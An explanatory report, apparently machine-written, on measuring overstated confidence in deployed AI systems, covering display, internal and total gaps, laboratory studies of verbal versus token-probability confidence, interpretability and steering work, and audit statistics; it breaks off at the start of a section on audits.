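# Monitoring Deployed AI Systems for Overstated Confidence

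## What a confidence display shows and what upward bias means

A confidence display is the part of an AI system's output that shows a user how likely an answer is to be right. It can be a number ("85%" under a chatbot's reply), a label ("High" beside a figure that software has read from an invoice), or the wording of the answer itself. People use these displays to decide which answers to accept and which to check.

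Monitoring a confidence display means comparing the confidence it shows over time with the system's internal scores and with how often its answers were right. The display has an upward bias if it persistently shows more confidence than the system's accuracy supports, by more than chance would explain. This bias can come from the model or from the software between the model and the screen, and the two sources require different fixes.

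### Forms of display

Google PAIR's *Explainability + Trust*, a chapter of a design guide for AI products, lists four kinds of confidence display: categories such as High, Medium and Low; percentages; ranked alternatives (poison oak, then maple, then blackberry, for a photo of a leaf); and graphics such as error bars. Chatbots can also express confidence through their wording. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) tested several of these indicators on 5,151 American users of generative AI. Each participant saw one chatbot answer about gardening, mathematics or medicine. Different groups saw the answer with a high or low label, a percentage (85% or 30%), a more prominent bubble, source icons with or without a sentence such as "Plant experts agree on this approach", or no indicator. The indicators slightly changed how participants saw the chatbot, but the effect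 disappeared once they learned whether the answer was correct.

Warren and colleagues had earlier interviewed eight users and found that they interpreted confidence percentages differently. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, some as the share of the answer that was accurate, and some as the share that came from the cited source. Several switched between these readings within a single interview. Monitoring requires one reading, and the natural choice is the chance of being right, because it can be tested by counting right answers.

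Confidence displays influence what people accept. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reviews an earlier experiment in which users accepted high-confidence recommendations more often than low-confidence ones, without making better decisions overall. If acceptance follows displayed confidence, an upward drift in the display will probably lead users to accept some wrong answers they would otherwise have rejected.

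### Internal scores

An internal score is a number, computed inside the system, that bears on how likely the answer is to be right. The oldest kind comes from classifiers, programs that sort inputs into fixed classes. A neural-network classifier first computes a raw value for each class, which can be any number. A formula called softmax then exponentiates each value and divides each result by their total, so the final scores lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. Raw values of 2 for "vehicle" and 0 for "animal" become 0.88 and 0.12. Franck, Driscoll and colleagues (2026) point out in *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* that nothing in the formula guarantees that these scores match how often the classifier is right, even though they look like probabilities.

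A language model writes text in small units called tokens and assigns a probability to every token it might write next. If the answer is a single letter on a multiple-choice test, the probability of that letter can serve as the confidence score. For longer answers, researchers often use the geometric mean of the token probabilities so that an answer does not score low merely because it is long.

Another approach is to ask the same question several times and see how far the answers agree. In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) drew five responses per question and used a second model to group those with the same meaning. They then computed the semantic entropy of the groups, which is low when most responses share a meaning and high when their meanings vary. A model can make the same mistake five times, so agreement does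 not guarantee that an answer is correct. Semantic entropy also does not run from 0 to 1 as a probability does, so it has to be converted before it can be subtracted from a displayed percentage.

An internal score doesn't establish whether an answer is correct, and the same answer from the same model can receive different scores depending on the text before it. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, took fixed answers from five open language models on four sets of questions and read each answer's token score with different text in front of it. The scores averaged 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answers, which also asked for a probability. The bare-question scores were below the models' accuracy in 18 of 20 combinations of model and question set, while the original-prompt scores were above it in all 20. A display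 averaging 90% would exceed the bare-question scores by 75 points and the original-prompt scores by 17. Anyone tracking that difference over months has to fix how the score is computed at the outset, or an edit to a prompt will look like a change in the model.

### From the score to the screen

Between the internal score and the user there may be several steps, and each can move the number.

*Recalibration* is a correction learned from past cases whose outcomes are known. Franck and colleagues applied one to a network that sorted 10,000 test images into vehicles and animals. Their formula raises the odds implied by the raw score to a power and multiplies the result by a constant. They estimated a power of 0.17 and a constant of 0.89 from the data, so a raw score of 0.99 for "vehicle" becomes about 0.66, and a raw score of 0.01 becomes about 0.29. Without this drastic correction, a product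 would show users the 99%. *Probability calibration*, a page in the documentation for the scikit-learn programming library, describes other methods, which fit an S-shaped curve or a rising staircase to the scores, or divide the classifier's raw values by one number, the "temperature", before softmax. Developers should fit any of these corrections on data that the model did not train on, because a model does better on its training data than on new cases, and a correction learned there leaves the probabilities too extreme.

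*Rounding* is mostly harmless. Showing 0.876 as 88% raises the displayed confidence by less than half a percentage point, and these shifts roughly cancel across many answers unless the software always rounds up.

*Mapping to labels* is less innocent, since the product team picks the cutoffs. In the documentation of Box, a company whose software extracts data from business documents, "High" starts at a score of 0.90 and anything under 0.70 is "Low". In ServiceNow's *Business App Mapping AI Agent confidence thresholds*, which covers a tool that links business applications to the services they use, "High" starts at 0.3. A score of 0.35 therefore gets opposite labels in the two products. This need not be an error on either side, because the scores may measure different things, but the word alone tells a user very little. Cutoffs also create cliffs. AlphaFold, a system that predicts protein structures,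 gives each part of a structure a score from 0 to 100, and one widely used database colours everything from 70 to 90 light blue and everything from 50 to 70 yellow. UCSF RBVI's *ChimeraX AlphaFold pLDDT Coloring* (2026) discourages that scheme because scores just above 70 look "deceptively more confident" than scores just below. (The AlphaFold score is not a probability of being right in any case. As EMBL-EBI's *pLDDT* explains, it estimates how well the prediction would agree with an experimental structure.)

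Many chatbots have no such chain of steps. The language model writes its own figure when a prompt asks for one. The prompt printed in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), for example, asks for a whole number from 0 to 100 in a separate request after the answer. That number is not calculated from a token probability, and only experiments can show how far the two diverge. The figures are also coarse. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, tested six models and found that each model's three most frequent values made up between 78% and 92% of its replies. If a new version of a model habitually writes 95 where the old one wrote 90, the average displayed confidence can rise by up to five points with no change in accuracy.

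### Calibration and the three gaps

A set of stated probabilities is well calibrated when it matches observed frequencies, so that about 80% of the answers given 80% are right. A system that is right 76% of the time and displays 76% on every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its display is no help in choosing which answers to check. Calibration refers only to comparisons with outcomes, a usage that Zhang and colleagues also insist on, so disagreement between a display and an internal score is not miscalibration.

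Take a batch of answers and compute three averages over it. Let D be the average displayed confidence, S the average internal score, and Y the share of answers that were right. The *display gap* is D − S, the *internal gap* is S − Y, and the *total gap* is D − Y. Adding the first two makes S drop out:

(D − S) + (S − Y) = D − Y

So the total gap is exactly the display gap plus the internal gap. This follows from arithmetic, with no assumption about the model, as long as all three averages cover the same answers. If outcomes exist for only 200 of 1,000 answers, the equality holds for those 200.

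Suppose that over 1,000 answers the display averages 90%, the internal score averages 82%, and 760 answers are right.

| Gap | Calculation | Size | Needs outcomes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Display gap | 90 − 82 | 8 points | No |
| Internal gap | 82 − 76 | 6 points | Yes |
| Total gap | 90 − 76 | 14 points | Yes |

A user who trusted the display would expect 900 right answers and get 760. Of the 14 points of excess confidence, 6 were already in the model's internal score and 8 were added when the score was converted for display. If the developer displayed the internal score directly, the average would fall to 82%, still 6 points too high.

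The display gap (displayed confidence minus internal score) and the internal gap (internal score minus accuracy) can cancel. If the internal score averages 70% and both the displayed confidence and accuracy average 76%, the display gap is +6 points and the internal gap is −6, so the displayed confidence matches accuracy on average. A good recalibration step often does the opposite, lowering a raw score that is too high and so producing a negative display gap by design. A positive display gap is therefore a reason to investigate further, but it does not establish an upward bias. A display gap of zero does not rule out upward bias either, because the display may be repeating an internal score that is too high.

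The display gap is attractive because a developer can compute it for every answer as soon as the answer appears, whereas the internal and total gaps have to wait until somebody checks the invoice field or the outcome of the predicted event is known. The developer must still have kept the scores. Box warns customers that it does not save or log its confidence scores and provides them only in the reply to each request, so a customer who wants a history has to store them. Labels such as "High" cannot be averaged until someone assigns them numbers, and the size of the gap then depends on the numbers chosen.

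### Confidence in an answer and the probability of an event

Many systems display the probability of an event, such as rain tomorrow or a patient's death after surgery. The direction of the bias then depends on whether the number is read as the probability of the event or as confidence in an answer. Suppose a hospital model gives every patient a 12% risk of death, but only 8% die. As a forecast of death, the number is 4 percentage points too high. As confidence in the answer "this patient will survive", it is 88% when it should be 92%, so it is too low.

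The image classifier of Franck and colleagues shows a different mismatch. Its raw scores were overconfident because they were too close to 0 and 1, which made them too low for some images and too high for others. Such errors can cancel out in an average. Suppose a classifier gives 500 images a 95% chance of showing a vehicle, and 80% of them do, and gives another 500 images a 5% chance, and 20% of them do. The average forecast is 50% and half the images show vehicles, so the gap is zero. But the classifier's confidence in its answer was 95% for every image, and only 80% of its answers were right, a gap of 15 points. Anyone measuring the gap therefore has to specify first whether the displayed confidence is the probability that the answer is right or the probability that the event occurs, which here is that the image shows a vehicle.

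### Opposite errors inside one average

Underconfidence on easy questions can also cancel out overconfidence on hard ones. Suppose a system answers 500 easy questions with an average displayed confidence of 85% and gets 95% right, then answers 500 hard ones with an average of 75% and gets 65% right. Average confidence and accuracy are both 80% overall, so the total gap is zero. But a user who asks only hard questions sees confidence that is 10 points too high on average.

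A mixture like this can also make the system appear to have changed when it hasn't. If hard questions grow from half of the traffic to 80%, the total gap rises from zero to 6 points, although the system handles each kind of question exactly as before. The gap is real, since displayed confidence is now too high on average, but it would be a mistake to retrain the model on the assumption that it has drifted. Computing the gaps separately for each kind of question and each band of displayed confidence avoids this mistake. Expected calibration error, a common summary, is computed by band but discards the sign of each band's gap, so it cannot distinguish upward from downward bias.

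### Bias from the first day and bias that comes later

Some systems display inaccurate confidence from launch. The scikit-learn documentation compares several standard classifiers on the same data and shows that different methods inherently distort probabilities in different ways. Naive Bayes pushes its probabilities towards 0 and 1, while a random forest, which averages many decision trees, rarely produces probabilities near either end. Neural networks with softmax outputs often need correction before use. Cutoffs and prompts can also inflate the displayed confidence from launch.

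Other systems start out well and get worse in use. Franck and colleagues describe, for example, a factory whose model for predicting failed parts no longer fits after a change in materials supplier, and a hospital whose model of surgical mortality no longer fits because treatments and patients have changed. The display can also change when the world and the model have not. Box notes that its suggested thresholds may change as more test data come in.

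The distinction between bias present from the start and bias that develops later determines what a monitor should compare against. A check that treats the system's first months as normal and looks for departures from them cannot detect a bias that was there all along, such as a display that always runs 14 points too high. Franck and colleagues therefore verify calibration first, recalibrate if necessary, and only then monitor for loss of calibration. A check against outcomes, such as whether answers shown with 90% confidence were right 90% of the time, can detect both kinds of bias, but it can show when the bias began only if someone has kept the answers in order.

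## Laboratory comparisons of stated and internal confidence in language models

Researchers measure the gap between a language model's written confidence figure and its token probabilities by recording both for the same answers. They usually use public test questions, which come with answer keys, and open models, whose token probabilities can be read by anyone who downloads the model.

The confidence figure that a model writes is called stated or *verbal confidence*. If a product shows that figure unchanged, it is also the displayed confidence in the gaps defined earlier.

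### Three tests of agreement

Zhang and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, on 30 open models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. About half were base models, trained only to continue text. The others were instruction-tuned models, further trained to follow requests, as chatbot models are. Each model chose answers in eight tasks with fixed answer options, from grammar judgements to general knowledge, and rated its confidence in each answer from 0 to 10. The internal score was the probability of the chosen option, computed with softmax over the options alone.

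The study tests agreement in three ways, and a model can do well on one and badly on the others. *Association* is whether the two scores rise and fall together from question to question. The study measures this with Pearson's correlation, r, which is 1 when the scores fall on a rising straight line and 0 when they have no linear relation. *Closeness* is whether the two scores are near each other on the same 0-to-1 scale. *Calibration*, as before, is how well verbal confidence alone matches outcomes.

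Suppose a model's token probabilities on four answers are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and it writes 80%, 85%, 90% and 95%. The two sets of scores are perfectly correlated, but the written figures are 37.5 points higher on average (the display gap). Another model writes 90% every time while its token probabilities range from 0.88 to 0.92. Its two scores are always close, but the written figure doesn't show which answers have the higher probability. Neither comparison measures accuracy, so either model could be right 90% of the time or 40% of the time.

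On individual questions, the correlation between the two scores averaged 0.135, which means that one score accounts for about 2% of the variation in the other. When the researchers averaged both scores over each combination of task, model and prompt, the correlation between the averages rose to 0.48. Most of that correlation comes from instruction-tuned models having high values on both scores. Among the averages for instruction-tuned models alone, the correlation was −0.005. A dashboard that plots weekly averages could mislead in the same way, because its two lines could move together even if the scores are barely correlated on individual answers.

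The instruction-tuned models had a slightly higher association than the base models (0.172 against 0.118, a difference that could be due to chance), but their verbal confidence was less well calibrated, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.287 against 0.191. Some of this difference in calibration may come from the prompts. The base models' prompts included worked examples with ratings around 5, while the instruction-tuned models' prompts included a format example with a rating of about 2, and the same study found that example ratings change the ratings a model gives.

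The token probabilities of the instruction-tuned models were no better. In a separate comparison within the study, their ECE was 0.286, almost exactly that of the verbal ratings, while for base models it was 0.13 to 0.14. Swapping the written figure for the token probability would therefore have gained almost nothing, on average, in the kind of model that people actually use. (Since ECE has no sign, none of these figures alone establishes an upward bias.)

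A high association between stated and internal confidence isn't evidence that a model is accurate. In one task, models had to pick the humorous misspelling of an artist's or film's name. Accuracy was low but the association was high, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that both confidence scores depended on how familiar the spelling looked. For free-text tasks, they used semantic entropy as the internal score. The ten instruction-tuned Llama and Mistral models had correlations between 0.15 and 0.59 on trivia questions, but no higher than 0.25 on questions about a passage.

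Verbal confidence still carries some information. Zhang and colleagues drew 16 answers per question from gpt-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model. A plain majority vote was right 73.1% of the time, and weighting each vote by the model's 0-to-10 confidence rating raised that to 78.3%. The ratings can help rank answers even where they are useless as probabilities.

### Small changes that move the written figure

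Zhang and colleagues also placed short remarks before the questions they gave to three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model, a rough measure of its size). Praise such as "Your last answer was perfect" raised the average rating from 8.43 to 8.81. Criticism also raised it, to 8.61, and irrelevant remarks, including one about discussing philosophy with a toaster, raised it to 8.65. The correlation between the ratings and token probability fell from 0.27 to between 0.13 and 0.18. An instruction to report the softmax probabilities did not significantly change the average rating or the correlation.

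These shifts of 2 to 4 percentage points are small compared with the gaps below, but large enough to appear in a monitor that averages thousands of answers. Users often praise and scold chatbots. If the effect holds in real conversations, which the experiment did not test, displayed confidence could gradually rise without any change to the model because users talk to it differently.

A new model version can also change the relation between the scores. From Qwen2.5 to Qwen3, the correlation fell from 0.34 to 0.22, while the ECE of verbal confidence barely changed (0.144 to 0.151). The ratings also became less spread out, with their standard deviation in the 14-billion-parameter base models falling from 1.23 to 0.71 on the ten-point scale. A developer who monitored only the correlation would have seen a marked deterioration after the upgrade, even though calibration was almost the same.

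### Splitting the excess on a hard test

Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, measured signed differences, so their results are easier to turn into gaps. Their five main models were instruction-tuned and had 3 to 8 billion parameters. For each prompt wording, each model answered 500 questions from MMLU-Pro, a test with ten options per question on which these models were right 16% to 29% of the time. The researchers then asked, in a follow-up request, for the model's confidence as a decimal between 0 and 1. The internal score was the probability of the chosen letter divided by the total probability of all valid letters.

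Every model's verbal confidence exceeded its accuracy by 60 to 78 points and its token probability by 25 to 60 points. Both differences come from the same answers, so subtracting the second from the first gives the internal gap, which is how far token probability exceeded accuracy. Karmakar and Chatterjee do not report the last column below, but it follows from their figures.

| Model | Total gap (points) | Display gap (points) | Internal gap (points) |
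|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 60.0 | 60.4 | −0.4 |
| Phi-4-mini | 60.8 | 46.6 | 14.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 70.7 | 49.0 | 21.7 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 67.3 | 33.7 | 33.6 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 78.4 | 25.3 | 53.1 |

Llama's token probability was about right on average, so all of its excess confidence was in the written figure. Gemma's token probability was already 53 points too high. Showing users the token probability instead of the written figure would have almost completely corrected Llama's average but left Gemma's badly wrong. A user reading the written figures would have seen gross overconfidence from both models, and this difference could not be seen from the total gap alone.

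The result was mostly the same when the follow-up question asked for a percentage instead of a decimal. Four of the five total gaps changed by less than 10 points. Llama's gap fell to 32 points, but that figure comes from a single prompt wording because the other wordings produced too few readable replies.

The result did not hold on four easier tests, which covered sentiment, news topics, logical relations between sentences, and school science. On these, the ECE of verbal confidence minus that of token probability was mostly near zero or negative, with individual results from about −0.32 to +0.30. A negative value means that verbal confidence was better calibrated. The 60-point gaps occurred on hard questions where small models do little better than guessing, so a developer should not expect them on ordinary traffic.

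### The internal score depends on its definition

The internal score in that table is one of several that researchers report under the same name. Suppose a model starting its reply to a multiple-choice question assigns a probability of 0.90 to the word "The", 0.06 to the letter B, and 0.04 to the other answer letters combined. One score is the raw probability of B, which is 0.06. Another is B's share of the total probability on the answer letters, which is 0.06/0.10, or 0.60. The raw probability reflects uncertainty about how the reply will start as well as uncertainty about the answer.

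Karmakar and Chatterjee computed the ECE with both the raw and the normalised probability for 125 combinations of model, test and prompt. The two results differed by 0.149 on average and by more than 0.20 in about a quarter of cases. In the worst case, Mistral on the sentiment test with an altered output format, the ECE was 0.891 with the raw probability and 0.066 with the normalised one. Kim and Kang's experiment, described earlier, changed token scores by changing the text before a fixed answer. In this comparison, the model, prompt and answers stayed the same and only the formula changed.

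Whether stated and internal confidence correlate positively or negatively can depend on which internal score is used. Zhang and colleagues compared one model's verbal confidence with token probability and with the entropy of the probabilities over the answer options. Verbal confidence correlated positively with token probability in 15 of 16 settings. Its correlation with negated entropy, which should also be positive if the scores agree, was often negative. On one task, the correlation was 0.82 with token probability and −0.20 with negated entropy. The two sets of results are not fully comparable, because the researchers also collected the verbal ratings differently for the entropy test.

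Even whether verbal confidence or token probability is better calibrated depends on the set-up. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, tested three 7-to-8-billion-parameter models on MATH, a set of competition problems that require worked solutions. The token probability of the answer had an ECE of 68 to 75 points, against 15 to 36 for verbal confidence, the opposite of the MMLU-Pro result. One likely reason is that, after a page of working, the final answer mostly restates what the page already contains, so its probability is high whether or not the working is sound. Karmakar and Chatterjee instead read the probability of a single letter before the model had written anything. Miao and Ungar also averaged 50 verbal ratings per question, which smooths out noise that a user would see in a single reply.

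Asking a model to rate its confidence can change the internal confidence being measured. When Zhang and colleagues removed the request for a rating, the average token probability of the base models rose from 0.57 to 0.62 under one of their prompts. For instruction-tuned models, the change was too small to distinguish from chance.

Keeping the definition of the internal score fixed therefore means storing the exact formula, the tokens it applies to, the prompt and the model version with each score. When any of these changes, it is safest to compute both the old and new scores on the same saved answers, so that analysts know how much the change shifted the scores before they interpret the series.

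### Missing figures and misread answers

Some replies contain no confidence figure that software can read. In Karmakar and Chatterjee's study, Mistral gave a readable figure for only one of 500 sentiment answers when the question used the plainest wording, but for 94% to 99% of them with three other wordings. Changing the plainest wording to request a percentage instead of a decimal raised its rate from 0.2% to 32%. The failure occurred with a particular combination of model and prompt, and an average over all prompts would have hidden it by giving a moderate-looking rate of 60% to 70%.

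Answers with no confidence figure distort the total gap between confidence and accuracy if the software leaves them out of the average confidence but includes them in the accuracy. Suppose 600 of 1,000 answers have a figure, the figures average 90%, and 80% of those 600 answers are right. The total gap for those answers is 10 points. If only 70% of all 1,000 answers are right, subtracting that overall accuracy from 90% gives 20 points instead. The correct calculation uses the same 600 answers for both averages. It doesn't cover the other 400, so a monitor needs a separate count of missing figures. A jump in that count may be the earliest sign that a prompt edit has broken something.

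The recorded outcomes can also be wrong. Karmakar and Chatterjee asked their models to reason step by step on the school science test, but their scoring program still read only the first character of each reply. Because replies now began with words like "Let" or "First", measured accuracy fell from 79.6% to 14.2%. Re-scoring the same replies by searching for the final answer gave 75.5%, and forcing the model to finish with a letter gave 80.8%. A monitor with this fault would have reported that the total gap had grown by about 65 points, even though the model was almost as accurate as before.

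### Images in poor light

*Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (Ferdous, 2026) compared stated and internal confidence in models that answer questions about pictures. Two models with about 2 billion parameters each identified the dish in 100 food photographs, choosing from four options. They then repeated the task with the photographs compressed, blurred, darkened, overexposed, tilted or reduced in resolution, at three levels of severity. Internal confidence was the average probability of the tokens in the answer.

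Qwen2-VL's verbal confidence averaged between 87% and 90% in each of the 19 conditions. Ferdous measured how well each score separated right answers from wrong ones using the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is chance. The AUROC was typically near 0.5 for verbal confidence and usually above 0.9 for token probability. The other model, SmolVLM, gave a readable confidence figure in only one of five attempts with its best prompt, so Ferdous could test only its token probability, which was weaker than Qwen2-VL's and in several conditions indistinguishable from chance.

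The headline contrast is less reliable than it looks because Qwen2-VL was right 99% of the time on the clean photographs, so its AUROC there depends on a single wrong answer. Conditions with more errors provide stronger evidence. On the most heavily downsampled photographs, with about eight wrong answers, token probability had an AUROC of 0.95 and verbal confidence had one of 0.50. That is still a small sample, from one set of photographs and one prompt per model.

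The most useful result for monitoring comes from the darkest photographs, where accuracy fell from 99% to 22%, slightly below chance. Verbal confidence fell by only 3 points and token probability by 6. The ECE was 0.650 for verbal confidence and 0.606 for token probability, which implies that the display gap was only about 4 points, compared with a total gap of 65. A monitor that compared verbal confidence with token probability would therefore have missed most of the overconfidence. Rescaling verbal confidence with a correction learned on clean photographs raised its ECE in the dark from 0.650 to 0.756. Ferdous recommends a separate check of image quality before the picture reaches the model.

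### Directions for accuracy and for confidence

Several research groups have looked inside language models to find out why their stated confidence doesn't match their accuracy. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. A linear probe is a weighted sum of these numbers, fitted to predict some quantity. Researchers treat its weights as a direction in the space of activations.

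Miao and Ungar fitted one probe to a model's activations to predict how often the model would answer a question correctly over 50 attempts, and another to predict the confidence it would state. In the Qwen2.5-7B base model, the accuracy probe's output had a correlation of 0.80 with actual accuracy even though the prompt had not mentioned confidence, so the activations contain information about likely correctness. But the directions the two probes found were almost perpendicular. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, stayed below 0.04 in every layer.

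Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are also nearly perpendicular, so the overlap found here is no greater than chance. Miao and Ungar then looked for a hidden connection with a broader comparison, extracting ten directions for each quantity. The average angle between the two sets was 76 to 80 degrees, compared with about 79 for random sets.

Computing the directions another way gave a different result. This method subtracted the average activations of low-confidence cases from those of high-confidence cases, and did the same for accuracy. The cosine similarity between the two directions reached +0.26 when the model only rated its confidence, but fell as low as −0.63 when the prompt asked for a rating and a solution in one reply. Miao and Ungar call this reversal "reasoning contamination" and suggest that signs of effort get mistaken for signs of confidence. This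 explanation is doubtful because their joint prompt requests the rating before the solution, so the model had not yet written any reasoning when it gave the number. Whatever the cause, ratings requested alone may behave differently from ratings requested with an answer, so a monitor should not mix them.

### Circuits that raise the written figure

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, looked for the parts of a model that raise its stated confidence. They used two instruction-tuned models with 3 billion parameters each, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. Each model answered a factual question and then, in a separate step, rated its confidence from 0 to 99. The researchers replaced each wrong answer in the transcript with the right one, kept everything else the same, and measured the change in the model's preference for high ratings over low ones. They kept the cases where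 that preference dropped sharply and traced which components accounted for the drop.

The components lay mainly in the middle and later layers, and largely the same ones appeared across three sets of questions. In the four settings that Zhao and colleagues tested, cutting a small network of 3,000 connections among them, out of more than 500,000, removed 74% to 79% of the preference for high ratings. This is causal evidence because the researchers intervened on the model.

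In a control experiment on Qwen, Zhao and colleagues replaced the model's wrong answer with another plausible wrong answer. The preference for high ratings fell by 7.7 on their scale, almost as much as the 8.5 drop when they substituted the right answer. An absurd replacement, such as "board game" for a person's occupation, lowered it by 8.7. The circuit evidently responds to whether the model itself gave the answer, and hardly at all to whether the answer is true. This would explain why a model gives a high rating even when its answer is wrong. It also fits the weak relation between the accuracy and confidence directions that Miao and Ungar found in different models.

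### Steering and its measured effect

Steering means adding or subtracting a fixed list of numbers to or from a model's activations while it runs. Miao and Ungar used it to raise and lower verbal confidence. Llama-3.1-8B's average confidence on MATH was 45% without steering, 18% with strong negative steering and 86% with strong positive steering. A list computed from mathematics problems also worked on trivia and general-knowledge questions.

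Applying the same adjustment to every answer moves all the confidence ratings in one direction, which doesn't help if some are too high and others too low. Miao and Ungar therefore used the accuracy probe to set a target confidence for each question and chose the steering strength that would produce it. On MATH, this cut the ECE of verbal confidence from 14.9 to 3.7 points for Llama, from 35.1 to 3.3 for Mistral and from 36.0 to 10.7 for Qwen.

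Zhao and colleagues steered their ten strongest components away from high confidence. On PopQA, a set of questions about facts of varying obscurity, the ECE fell from 0.492 to 0.111 for Qwen and from 0.570 to 0.020 for Llama. The reductions were smaller on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam (from 0.281 to 0.188 for Qwen and from 0.171 to 0.074 for Llama). The method also worked on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. But on PopQA, the setting that gave Llama its lowest ECE did not give it its lowest Brier score, which is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome. Unlike the ECE, the Brier score also penalises ratings that fail to separate right answers from wrong ones. Pushing every rating towards the average accuracy is enough to lower the ECE, but it discards whatever information the ratings contained.

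Zhao and colleagues compared two interventions, steering and a cruder method that overwrites the components, with Platt scaling, an ordinary recalibration method that applies the S-shaped correction described in the scikit-learn documentation. Platt scaling had a lower ECE than either intervention in all four comparisons. In one, its ECE was 0.016, against 0.103 for the best steering result. Platt scaling needs a batch of answers with known outcomes, but so does steering, because computing its adjustment requires identifying wrong answers. Zhao and colleagues do not claim to beat such corrections. Their experiment is valuable as evidence about causes, and a developer who only wants to display more accurate confidence should try Platt scaling first.

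Monitors may need to treat confidence expressed in words differently from confidence expressed in numbers. In *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026) gave the model Qwen3-4B short stories, such as one about a pencil hidden in one of three boxes. In the 300 stories where the evidence left the answer open, the model still gave a definite answer 14% of the time when it could hedge with words such as "might", and 27% of the time when the prompt invited it to write "I don't know". When asked for a rating from 1 to 5, it gave a 5 in 80% of these stories.

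Mazzaccara and colleagues then found 20 internal features that promote hedging and strengthened them. This corrected 32 of 34 errors in wording and 30 of 82 failures to abstain, but only 1 of 241 numerical errors, because the model's probability of writing "5" was already about 0.95. For this model, at least, the same uncertainty could appear in the wording of an answer but not in its numerical score. A product team that replaces hedged wording with a number could therefore bias stated confidence upward without changing the model.

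### Training as a cause and as a remedy

Many chatbots go through preference training, in which people, or a model fitted to their judgements, compare replies and the training makes the preferred kind more likely. This is a plausible cause of overstated confidence, since raters may prefer replies that sound sure. Zhao and colleagues did not test this themselves, but they cite Leng and colleagues (2025) and He and colleagues (2023) as finding that such training worsens verbal overconfidence, or that models which have had it are often more overconfident than their predecessors.

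Ferdous cites a result that seems to point the other way. Tian and colleagues (2023) found that in preference-trained models, verbal confidence can be better calibrated than sampling-based estimates of the token probabilities. The two findings are compatible, because training could worsen the calibration of both scores but have a larger effect on token probability. The averages of Zhang and colleagues fit that pattern, with an ECE about 0.10 higher in instruction-tuned than in base models for verbal confidence and about 0.15 higher for token probability. But instruction tuning usually combines preference training with training on example replies, so this comparison cannot separate their effects. Zhao and colleagues propose the right experiment, which is to run the same tests on one model after each stage of its training.

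Further training might also repair the link between internal and stated confidence. Cacioli (2026) tried this on Gemma 3 4B in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, registering the plan publicly before collecting the evaluation data. The unmodified model gave near-maximum confidence on 97.7% of trivia answers but was right on only 57.2%. Its verbal confidence had an AUROC of 0.554, barely above chance, while a probe on its activations reached 0.805. Cacioli had the model answer each training question ten times and converted the number of right answers into a target confidence, from 5% for none to 95% for ten. He then trained the model to state that confidence after its answer.

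The registered attempt failed, with AUROC falling to 0.509 and accuracy dropping by 7.6 points. To avoid teaching the model wrong answers, the training data included only questions on which its most common answer was right. This removed nearly all the low confidence targets, so the model learned to write 95% every time.

Cacioli then dropped the filter and trained on all 2,000 questions. The AUROC rose to 0.774, while a control model trained on randomly shuffled targets stayed at 0.501. He labels this version exploratory because he devised it after seeing the earlier failure, and nobody has replicated it. Accuracy on trivia fell again, by 7.5 points. The targets counted correct answers, not just matching ones, so the method required an answer key and could not teach confidence without outcome data.

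The repaired model almost always stated its confidence as either 5% or 95%, in nearly equal numbers. Of the answers marked 95%, 77.1% were right, as were 22.3% of those marked 5%. Average confidence and accuracy both work out to about 50%, less than 1 point apart. But confidence was about 18 points too high for the answers marked 95% and about 17 points too low for those marked 5%, so opposite errors again cancelled in the average.

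### From small open models to frontier systems

None of the experiments that measured both stated and internal confidence used a frontier model (one of the most capable at the time). Most of the models had 2 to 8 billion parameters. The largest in Zhang and colleagues' study had 14 billion, apart from Mixtral, which combines eight 7-billion-parameter networks. The evidence on frontier models in these studies comes from earlier work and covers only stated confidence. Cacioli reports that seven frontier models previously failed his validity screen. Ferdous cites Borszukovszki and colleagues (2025), who found GPT-4 Vision, Gemini Pro Vision and Claude 3 Opus overconfident on degraded images, but those models are several generations old.

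The sizes of the gaps almost certainly do not carry over to frontier models. A model that is right 20% of the time can be overconfident by as much as 80 points, but one that is right 90% of the time can be overconfident by at most 10. Mazzaccara and colleagues also cite studies in which larger models and step-by-step reasoning reduced overconfidence, and they ran Qwen3-4B with its reasoning mode off. However, people ask frontier models harder questions than they ask small ones, and the MMLU-Pro results suggest that verbal confidence is least accurate on hard questions.

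It is reasonable to start by assuming that a larger model is biased the same way, but not that it has the same split between display gap and internal gap, which varied from one extreme to the other among five small models on the same test. The circuits and directions are even less likely to carry over. Zhao and colleagues found different components in Qwen and Llama models of the same size, and Miao and Ungar say that their result may not hold at larger scales.

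The measurement problems carry over best to other models because they arise from formulas and software. A normalisation choice, an unreadable reply or a scorer that scores the wrong part of the output will distort the figures for a model of any size. The provider would have to run the comparison for a frontier model, since outsiders seldom have access to the internal scores.

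## Checking one sample: the statistics of an audit

The laboratory studies used test questions that came with an answer key. An auditor of a deployed system has no key and must check a batch of past answers to find out which were right. This checking is usually the most laborious part of a sample audit, so the auditor needs to know how large a bias must be for a given number of checked answers to reveal it.

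### Testing for an upward bias

The auditor first has to decide which number counts as the displayed confidence, and should choose the one that users see. In *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon*, Khan and Misri (2026) examined Laya, a model that reads a text such as a support ticket and gives a probability for each option on a list. Its replies contain two confidence fields. On 1,040 test items, the model got 68.8% right, while one field averaged 71.8% and the other 46.9%, so the total gap was +3 points with the first field and −22 with the second.

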